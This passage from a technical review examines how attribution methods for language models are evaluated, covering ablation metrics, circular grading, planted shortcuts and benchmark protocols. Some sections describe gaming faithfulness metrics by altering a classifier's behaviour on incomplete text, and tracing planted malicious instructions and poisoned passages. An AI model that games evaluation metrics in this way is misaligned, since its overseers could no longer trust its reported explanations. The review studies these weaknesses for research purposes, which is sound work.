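The original method gets the best possible value, 0. Anyone who can run the model can also turn most attribution metrics into attribution methods, by searching for the scores that maximise the metric. This is possible because most of these metrics need only the input, the scores, and the model's output on altered inputs. Zhou and Shah call such metrics solvable, and describe the relationship as a duality between definitions and evaluations.

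When researchers test a model's accuracy, they avoid circularity by keeping the correct labels from the model. A metric based on ablation has no hidden labels, because an attribution method can run the same ablations as the grader.

Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out, which they call occlusion, is optimal on two standard metrics without any search. One is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the drops in the model's output when each word is deleted alone. The leave-one-out scores are those drops, so the correlation is 1. The other is whether a classifier changes its decision when the method's top-ranked word is deleted. Leave-one-out gives the top rank to the word whose deletion most lowers the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the decision changes when this probability falls below one half. So if there is a word whose deletion alone changes the decision,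 deleting the top-ranked word changes it too.

This second result can fail with three or more classes, although Zhou and Shah state it without that restriction. Suppose the predicted class has probability 0.50. Deleting one word lowers it to 0.35 and leaves the other classes at 0.33 and 0.32, so the decision stays the same. Deleting another word lowers it only to 0.40 but raises a rival class to 0.45, so the decision changes. Leave-one-out would choose the first word. Zhou and Shah's experiments use two classes, where the result holds.

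### Testing for over-optimisation

A metric for the quality of attributions can also be used to search for the attribution with the best score. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah tested this with a beam search that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency and beats LIME and other methods on that score.

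They first graded the search on four metrics that it had not optimised. The table adds a metric for how many words must be removed before the decision changes, and another for whether the model's output rises steadily as words are restored from least to most important.

| Method | Deleting the top word changes the decision (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before the decision changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
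|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradient size | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Random scores do best on the last metric, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a fundamental flaw in the metric. Beam search comes first on one of the other three and third on two, so it hasn't merely exploited the details of one formula. But all four metrics delete words from the input of the same classifier, so they can't be used to tell whether the search exploits the classifier's reaction to deletion itself. Hase and colleagues found signs of that problem when they trained classifiers on incomplete text and the best fragments became much less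 sufficient.

The second test checked whether beam search's score would survive small changes to its ranking. The search might rank a word highly because deleting it has a large effect in one particular partial sentence, whereas LIME and SHAP average over many partial sentences. In that case, slightly reordering the ranking should ruin the score. Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to 4, in sentences that averaged 19 words. At a standard deviation of 4, two words with adjacent ranks swap places about 43% of the time. Beam search's results worsened slightly faster than those of other methods on two metrics but were still the best. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfits the model only slightly, if at all.

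These tests suggest that optimising a metric doesn't necessarily produce bad attributions. But a method's score on the metric it optimises is still poor evidence that it is better than other methods, because those methods were not optimised for it.

### Sharing a way of removing text

The way a test removes words can also decide which method wins, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, demonstrated with a BERT classifier of sentiment. They compared three methods:

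- Leave-one-out deletes a word.
- Marg averages over the words that a language model considers likely in its place.
- HEDGE replaces all the other words with padding tokens and measures how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes.

They graded the methods by deleting the top-ranked words, by replacing those words with likely alternatives, and by padding the words each method rated unimportant. Higher scores are better in every column.

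| Method | Deleting top words | Replacing top words | Padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that these tests measure how similar two attribution methods are instead of measuring faithfulness, and that researchers shouldn't use them for quantitative comparisons.

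The results support a narrower conclusion, because Marg leads leave-one-out by only 0.013 in the replacement test. HEDGE came last in both tests on the top-ranked words. It won only when the researchers padded the unimportant words instead, changing both the removal method and the words removed. That test measures whether the important words are sufficient, while the other two measure whether they are necessary. So HEDGE's win reflects an objective it shares with the test, as well as a shared way of removing text.

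Zhou and Shah found that directly optimising some metrics can give good attributions, though they note that others have used a metric's preference for certain methods as an argument against the metric. The two positions are compatible, because a method can be good even though its high score on the metric it optimises is not evidence of that.

The comparison is more informative if researchers grade every method on the metrics closest to its competitors' procedures. If HEDGE had won the deletion test, similarity between its procedure and the test couldn't have explained the result.

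### TreeFinder and ContextCite have different targets

Pirenne and colleagues used the combined necessity and sufficiency score to guide TreeFinder's search, build the reference and grade groups of sentences, though not always with the same weight. ContextCite instead predicts the logit of the answer's probability, which Pirenne and colleagues say "slightly modifies the objective".

The difference isn't always small. The combined score tests a sentence when it is the only text present and when it is the only text missing. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences in each ablation, so its weights estimate a sentence's average effect when about half of the others are missing.

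The earlier question about Red's share of the seats, where any two of three sentences give the answer, shows how much this can matter. One sentence alone doesn't help, and removing one leaves the other two, so the reference gives each of the three the same score as an irrelevant sentence. With enough ablations, ContextCite gives each of them about half of the total effect on the answer, because exactly one of the other two is present half of the time. A benchmark based on that reference would give ContextCite no credit for finding evidence that the reference misses.

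TreeFinder generally placed the second to fifth reference sentences higher than ContextCite did. This shows that TreeFinder better approximates a ranking by the combined score, but not that it better identifies what the model relied on. Giving ContextCite more ablations can't remove a gap caused by its different objective.

The comparisons that TreeFinder lost are more informative. TracLLM got better group scores on LooGLE questions whose evidence was close together, even though TreeFinder had the advantage of searching with almost the same score used to grade it. The shared objective therefore can't explain TracLLM's lead.

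### Learning from the signal that grades a method

Three recent systems learn from ablations or similar interventions, but their developers tested them in different ways. The usual precaution, testing on data that the system did not see in training, can show whether the system learned a general pattern, but not whether the training signal measures reliance.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed AT2, which predicts the effects of ablations from attention weights. It gives each attention head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a source $s_i$ by

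$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_h \theta_h\,A_h(s_i),$$

where $A_h(s_i)$ is the head's total attention to the tokens of the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 model calls. After that, AT2 needs no ablations for a new answer, and computing its scores takes less than half as long as one model call.

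Training maximises the correlation between the summed scores of the sources that remain after an ablation and the logit of the answer's probability. One of the two evaluation metrics, the linear datamodeling score, is almost the same quantity but uses rank correlation. The other metric is the top-5 log-probability drop.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 unseen examples from each dataset. It performed about as well as a surrogate model fitted separately to each example using many ablations, and better than average attention or gradients. It also did about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions instead of examples from the task being tested. AT2 therefore learned a pattern that carries over to new texts. The comparison with average attention is less fair, because average attention was not trained on ablations.

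In a separate experiment that used the correct answers to HotpotQA questions, the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages with average attention or a surrogate model fitted to 32 ablations. The test doesn't depend on the ablation metrics, but it measures whether the passages were useful, not whether they affected the original answer. If the model had overlooked the crucial passage the first time, a method that ranked that passage first would improve the new answer but misreport what the original answer was based on.

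SelfCite avoids grading a method with its own training signal. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model for citing a set of sentences $r$ by

$$\text{reward}(r) = v(r) - v(C \setminus r),$$

where $v$ is the log-probability of the statement being cited. For any one statement, this ranks sets of sentences in exactly the same order as Pirenne and colleagues' equally weighted score, which also depends only on the difference between these two terms. If the researchers had graded SelfCite by that score, an improvement would only have shown that the optimisation worked.

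They instead used LongBench-Cite, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. They started with LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite, and sampled ten possible citations for each statement. Choosing the one with the highest reward raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations, then again choosing among ten samples, raised it to 79.1.

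Citing more text might by itself improve recall, and the citations with the highest reward tended to be slightly longer. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations in the training data, so that length alone wouldn't distinguish good citations from bad ones. The trained model's citations still grew from an average of 83.5 to 105.7 tokens before the final round of sampling. The added length may explain some of the improvement in recall, but precision also rose on all five datasets.

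LongCite-8B had learned from annotated citations, so the researchers also tried a version that started with citations from ContextCite. Its F1 rose from 65.7 to 71.5. These results are good evidence that an ablation reward can help a model find supporting text. They don't show that the model relied on that text, because GPT-4o judged only whether the sentences supported the statements.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to state whether outside information had changed their answers. For example, they gave a model a question with a user's suggested answer, then ran the model on the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite the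 suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They left out the remaining cases.

Their method, CREDIT, keeps the model's reasoning and answer but rewrites the final line, which states what the answer relied on, to match the label. The model then trains on the corrected responses. The test labels come from the same removal rule, but the test questions are new, and the researchers generally recomputed the labels for each model.

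The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on influential and non-influential information. Chance is 0.50. For user suggestions, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. To check whether the model had only learned to write plausible final lines, they trained another copy with the final lines shuffled between examples. That copy scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels. On a larger set that included questions from a collection never used in training, CREDIT scored 0.79.

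A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever it matches the answer also scores well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the model and question set. It works because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The rule does no better than chance on the harder test, which includes only answers that match the suggestion. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on that test from 0.49 to 0.77.

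The training transferred only partly to other kinds of information. It covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on question metadata, which the training didn't include, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either a suggestion or nothing.

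The tests show that CREDIT helps a model predict the result of removing information. Zhou and colleagues state that this measures dependence, not internal reliance. Information that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway is defined as having no influence, and testing on new questions can't show whether that definition is right.

### Using a metric to validate itself

A method's good score on a metric it optimises doesn't show that the metric is valid. Pirenne and colleagues come close to this mistake when they interpret TreeFinder's advantage over ContextCite as evidence that attribution methods need both necessity and sufficiency. They built the reference from both, so we would expect a method that uses both to match it better. The same applies to their finding that a weight of 0.25 on necessity worked better than 0 or 1, since the reference also used an intermediate weight.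 If they had built the reference from sufficiency alone, a weight of 0 would probably have matched it best.

Comparing metrics raises a similar difficulty. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Huang and Chan later corrected. The paper assessed these metrics by their diagnosticity, which is how often a metric rates a real method's scores as more faithful than random ones. This assumes that the real scores are more faithful, which is what the metrics are supposed to establish.

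| Metric | Average diagnosticity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary normalised sufficiency | 0.349 |
| Soft-NS | 0.462 |
| Ordinary normalised comprehensiveness | 0.394 |
| Soft-NC | 0.529 |

Random choice would give 0.5 if there were no ties, so only Soft-NC did better, and only slightly. Zhao and Aletras treat the increases as evidence that the soft measures are better. But diagnosticity can't distinguish a poor metric from attribution methods that are no better than random, since either could lower it. The method most often rated above random scores also differed between metrics. Under Soft-NC it was DeepLIFT, which had one of the lowest rates under ordinary comprehensiveness.

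In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that a high score needn't reflect a better explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether a classifier's input was a complete text, only the words an attribution method had selected, or everything except those words. They then returned the original classifier's prediction for complete texts, and whatever confidence would give the best score for the other two.

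On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the predictions on complete reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than LIME's 0.38 on the original classifier.

The new scores measure how removing words affects the altered classifier, but they can't be used to infer how it handles complete reviews, because it behaves differently when words are missing. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Shah, who kept the model fixed and optimised the explanations, whereas Hsia and colleagues kept the explanations fixed and changed the model. The danger is greatest when developers train a model to score well on these metrics, since training may change its response to incomplete text without improving its explanations.

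Using a separate model as the grader doesn't solve the problem either. Hsia and colleagues also got optimal scores from EVAL-X by selecting words that merely encoded the predicted label.

### When the ablation result is the goal

Much of the circularity disappears if researchers declare in advance that the full ablation result is the quantity they want to estimate. Comparing a fast method with the slow, exact calculation then measures how accurate the estimate is, and researchers can do this without first proving that the ablation result is important.

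Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take this approach. They define their target as the exact leave-one-out scores of a large model, mainly Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and look for ways to approximate them with less computation:

- **Caching:** Removing a sentence doesn't change how the model processes the text before it, so the program can reuse that part of the computation. This halves the work in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.
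- **Hierarchical scoring:** The program first removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and then scores only their sentences.
- **Proxy models:** A smaller model from the same family measures how the probability of the large model's answer changes.
- **Pruning:** The smaller model discards unimportant sources, and the large model scores the rest.

Combining these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Attributing an answer can then take about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

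Liu and colleagues used HotpotQA to test the assumptions behind the shortcuts. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores. The large model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest retained 85% of the sources that mattered unusually much to the large model.

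To grade complete methods, they used a statistical test to find the sources with unusually high exact scores, then measured how highly each method ranked those sources. On HotpotQA and two other question sets, AttriBoT was the most accurate method for a given computing time, across a wide range of computing times. It could match ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation.

This comparison measures how closely each method matches exact leave-one-out scores for a given amount of compute. It doesn't show that ContextCite is a worse attribution method, because ContextCite estimates the effect of removing many sources at once. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe AttriBoT as more faithful to leave-one-out scores than earlier methods.

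Pirenne and colleagues could make a similar claim for TreeFinder. On LooGLE, it needs about a tenth as many model calls as scoring every sentence individually. The reference ranking is a reasonable standard for testing how much accuracy TreeFinder loses by making fewer calls. They would then need to report that loss, and could not use the same ranking to show that TreeFinder identifies reliance better than ContextCite.

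A correlation of 0.97 in AttriBoT means that sentence effects within paragraphs usually add up on HotpotQA, but it doesn't rule out exceptions. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are in the same paragraph, removing that paragraph lowers the log-probability by 5.9, but their leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.2. Hierarchical scoring would keep the paragraph and then give both sentences low scores, just as the exact calculation does.

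The large and small models may agree because they rely on the same sentences, but they are also scoring the same answer, and a sentence that states the answer will probably make it more likely under either model. When the text contains such a sentence, the benchmark has limited power to distinguish a method that follows one model's reliance from one that simply finds that sentence.

Even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out would have the same limits. If a malicious instruction appears twice, for example, the method could still miss both copies, because deleting either one alone changes little.

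## Checks that do not depend on the same ablation

A check on an attribution method is independent if it uses information that the method can't compute from the model and the input, which Zhou and Shah call privileged information. Human labels meet this condition because the method can't compute what an annotator marked. But they record what supports an answer, and the check also needs information about what the model uses. Researchers get such information mainly by planting the evidence or building the network themselves.

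### Shortcuts planted in a training set

A shortcut is a superficial feature, such as a single word, that lets a classifier predict a label without using the rest of the text. Developers want attribution methods to reveal shortcuts, but nobody knows beforehand which ones a classifier has learned from ordinary data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol that plants a shortcut and tests how highly each method ranks it. They compared many configurations of four popular methods and found that some that others had dismissed as inferior uncovered shortcuts better than those considered superior.

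Zhou and Shah used the protocol's two measures in a test on film reviews. They gave every review a random label, so that nothing in the original wording could predict it, and then edited the text so that it did. In one version, they added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end. In another, they added a short sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" or "This is a great movie!" In the last, they replaced common words throughout the review. For example, every article became "a" for one label and "the" for the other, and every punctuation mark became a full stop or a comma.

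Each version had a two-sided form, in which reviews with either label got planted text, and a one-sided form, in which reviews labeled negative stayed unchanged. The table shows precision. If a review contains four planted words, precision is the share of a method's top four words that are planted.

| Method | One word, two-sided | One word, one-sided | Sentence, two-sided | Sentence, one-sided | Replacements, two-sided | Replacements, one-sided |
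|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gradient size | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The single-word test is too easy. Three methods find the word every time, so the test can't separate them, and the evidence in natural text is rarely all in one word. The replacement test is harder because it changes 27% of the words on average. Leave-one-out falls to 0.40, presumably because deleting one replaced word leaves several others that indicate the same label.

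Beam search, which optimises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, beats LIME on one-sided sentences but loses to it on two-sided ones. In the one-sided form, deleting "This is a great movie!" leaves an unaltered review, which the classifier saw with the negative label during training. The deletion should therefore flip the prediction, so ranking those words first raises comprehensiveness. In the two-sided form, every training review had a planted sentence, so the classifier never learned to give the opposite label to a review without one, and its prediction may hardly change after the deletion.

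Zhou and Shah describe this as a mismatch between the metric and some kinds of planted evidence. Gradient size shows the opposite pattern, scoring poorly on most metrics that delete words but beating beam search on two-sided sentences. When a model answers from a supplied text, a question with many possible answers is probably more like the one-sided form, because no particular answer should stay likely once the evidence is gone. A yes/no question may be more like the two-sided form.

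The precision figures also assume that the classifier uses every planted word. But it may need only "recommend" to recognise "Surely recommend it!", in which case a method loses precision for correctly ranking "it" low. LIME does better than beam search on the protocol's other measure, the position of the lowest-ranked planted word, even on one-sided sentences. On average, that word is 32% of the way down LIME's ranking and 38% of the way down beam search's.

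### Models that ignore what was planted

A trained model can also ignore some of the planted evidence. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which the intended evidence was objects at the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A grader who counted both groups of objects as correct would penalise a method for rightly giving the central ones no credit.

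An experimenter has to confirm that the model uses the planted evidence before using it to grade attribution methods. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actor names in film reviews as shortcuts and knew how these names affected the classifier's output. They found attention heads that attend to the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. This is better evidence of reliance than high accuracy because it connects the planted names to the model's computation.

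### Networks built by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the network at all. They set its weights by hand, so that it finds the most common of several listed colours in an image. One part of the network detects a colour, such as red 255, green 127 and blue 0, in a single pixel:

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr).$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the pixel has the required value and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 only when all three values match. The rest of the network counts the matching pixels for each colour. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore know, without removing anything, that every pixel of a listed colour matters.

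They also built a version that imitates a trained network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. When a pixel's colour is neither on the list nor the background colour, extra channels with random connections switch on and disturb the count. They ranked attribution methods by F1 against the pixels that truly support the output, then tested how well three ablation metrics reproduced that ranking. Insertion adds pixels in the order a method ranks them, and Deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N compares the total score of a group of pixels with the effect of removing the group.

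| Metric | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours disturb the count |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion gives almost no information about the true ranking once unfamiliar colours disturb the count. This confirms in a controlled setting that a model's reaction to altered inputs can change which attribution method looks best. But Insertion reaches only 0.42 even without that disturbance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the true ranking uses F1, which depends on the size of each pixel's score, while Insertion depends only on the order of the scores.

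The reference value that replaces a removed pixel also affects the result. Integrated Gradients and occlusion (the image version of leave-one-out) both had an F1 above the pass mark of 0.5 when the reference was the true background, a very dark grey. They failed when it was black, a common default that is only slightly darker.

A hand-built network gives the experimenter the most control but is the least like the models people want to explain. The one Zhang, Li and colleagues built counts colours and is not a transformer. They present the test as a way to catch unreliable methods. A method that passes may still fail on a trained language model.

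### A secret message in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on trained language models. They hid a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in unrelated essays and asked the model for the password. The names are invented, so the model can't know the answer from training. The researchers also checked that the model answered correctly before they computed any attributions. With both precautions, the answer very likely came from the planted sentence.

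Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of a method's total score that falls on the general instructions, the secret message and the question. They varied the length of the irrelevant text and placed the message at different depths. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, where the three relevant parts total about 75 tokens. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

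| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant to irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant to irrelevant, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient size | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention) | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
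| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

The last two columns suggest that AT2's hit ratio falls because the longer text has over four times as many irrelevant tokens, whose small scores add up. AT2's average score for a relevant token is about three and a half times that for an irrelevant one at both lengths. Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret the falling hit ratios as a collapse of existing methods on long texts, but a method could rank all 75 relevant tokens first and still have a low hit ratio on a long text.

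A method could also get a 100% hit ratio without finding the secret message if it put its entire score on the question. Although the essays are irrelevant to the password, deleting them could still shift the model's probabilities, so a small score for an essay token isn't necessarily wrong.

Attention Bias Optimization, the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose, does best throughout. It adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the network's attention scores for each token $i$ and minimises

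$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for raising attention to many tokens. The final values of $\alpha_i$ are the attribution scores. They show where extra attention would make the answer more likely, which is not quite what the model relied on. If a model had overlooked an important sentence, this method could give that sentence a high score.

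The planted sentence is also easier to find than most natural evidence because it repeats nearly every word of the question. A program that only matched words could locate it without running the model. In a variant, the researchers hid three messages with different passwords, and models consistently gave the first password. Word matching couldn't tell these messages apart, so they would be a harder test of attribution.

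### Invented facts in training documents

Experimenters can apply the same idea to training data by inventing facts that only known documents contain. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, and asked it about these functions in a format that the documents never used. They then tested whether attribution methods could find the documents from which the model learned each fact.

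The gradient-based method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the questions reduced its recall to almost zero. BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by shared words, did well throughout because the function names appeared in both the questions and the right documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future benchmarks need evidence that word matching can't find.

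BM25 ranks supplied texts without using the model, so its success can't show what the model relied on. If such a method scores well on a benchmark, other methods' good scores on that benchmark are weak evidence that they track the model's reliance.

### Usefulness as a check

Zhou and Shah argue that researchers should evaluate explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to a practical task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the sources ContextCite identified helped a model verify its own statements and consistently exposed text that an attacker had planted. The model also gave better answers on several benchmarks when it answered again using only the most relevant sources.

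Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested pruning by deleting the tokens with the lowest attribution scores from the texts of a question-answering benchmark, then measuring how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly.

| Method | 10% of tokens deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 59.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient size | 80.5% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 82.1% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
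| Attention Bias Optimization | 82.3% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

Gradient size looked little better than equal scores in the hidden-message test on long texts, but here it is far better. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, pruning depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, so the better result here supports the view that the hit ratio makes some methods look worse than they are.

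As with AT2's passages on HotpotQA, better answers don't show that the remaining text produced the original answer. A search engine given only the question could also select text that improves answers. Another test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. They blanked out the prompt words that each method identified as the cause of toxic output, which lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.24 with their own method and to 0.28 with AT2. But deleting any offensive words from a prompt would probably make the output less toxic, whether or not the attribution was accurate.

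Finding poisoned passages is a better check because the experimenter knows what the attacker inserted. Using this check, Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, found that leave-one-out is weak when instructions are repeated. The high precision of TracLLM and single-text scoring is harder to interpret, because a filter that looked for suspicious commands might also find the passages, and it would flag them even if the model had ignored them.

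An experimenter could separate the two explanations by putting the same malicious instruction into two matched prompts, one where the model obeys it and one where it doesn't. A filter would flag the instruction in both prompts, but an accurate attribution method should give it a high score only where it changed the answer.

### Criteria that contradict each other

Even without measurement error, there may be no single correct ranking of attribution methods. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with an example that has four features, which we can treat as sentences. The model's score for its answer is 20 with all four sentences and 0 with none. Deleting only sentence 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

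The table compares three sets of attribution scores, each with a different pair of sentences ranked highest. The first criterion is the average squared difference between each sentence's attribution score and the drop from deleting only that sentence. The last column gives the combined necessity and sufficiency score, with the two weighted equally.

| Top two sentences | Squared error (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Combined score (lower is better) |
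|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 7.5 |

Each pair scores best on one of the three original criteria. Sentence 1 has by far the largest leave-one-out score, but sentences 1 and 2 do little on their own. Sentences 3 and 4 have the smallest leave-one-out scores, but removing both nearly destroys the answer. The model's behavior isn't strange, since adding a sentence never lowers its score. The example shows that such reversals can happen, but because it is artificial, it doesn't show how often.

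Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims. Highlighted sentences might mean that the answer depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. More data can't settle which of these the highlighting means, because that depends on what people use the explanation for.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4. The split is a defensible way to divide responsibility,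 but the notice leaves out the most useful correction.

A reference set therefore represents one claim about the model. A method that disagrees with the set may be wrong, or it may be measuring something different. Planted evidence often hides this difference. When one sentence contains the only statement of an invented fact, that sentence is sufficient and necessary and has the highest leave-one-out score. All the criteria then identify the same sentence, so success on such a test doesn't show how a method will behave when evidence is redundant or spread over several sentences.

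### A protocol for a benchmark without human labels

1. State what the attributions are for, and choose the score to match. The four-sentence example shows that this choice can reverse a ranking.
2. Fix the model, the prompt and the answers. Report separately on questions that the model answers almost as well without the text, because their correct reference set may be empty.
3. On a sample of short contexts, score every set of up to three sentences. On longer ones, use the best group that any search or competing method finds. The question about the Red party's seats shows that greedy search can miss the best pair.
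4. Give every method the same number of tokens, and compare the scores of the chosen groups instead of their overlap with the reference. Otherwise a method can gain by keeping more text, or lose by choosing the other copy of a repeated fact.
5. Repeat the comparison with a second way of removing text. In AttributionLab, unfamiliar inputs alone cut one metric's correlation with the true ranking from 0.42 to 0.02.
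6. Plant invented facts in the same contexts, and change each planted value to confirm that the model's answer changes with it. A trained network can ignore planted evidence and still be perfectly accurate. Include repeated facts and facts that take two sentences to work out, because a single planted word didn't separate LIME, leave-one-out and beam search.
7. Grade word matching and random selections alongside the real methods. BM25's success on invented facts shows how well a method can do without consulting the model.
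8. Publish the chosen groups and report each check separately, since an average would hide reversals. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attribution scores, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.
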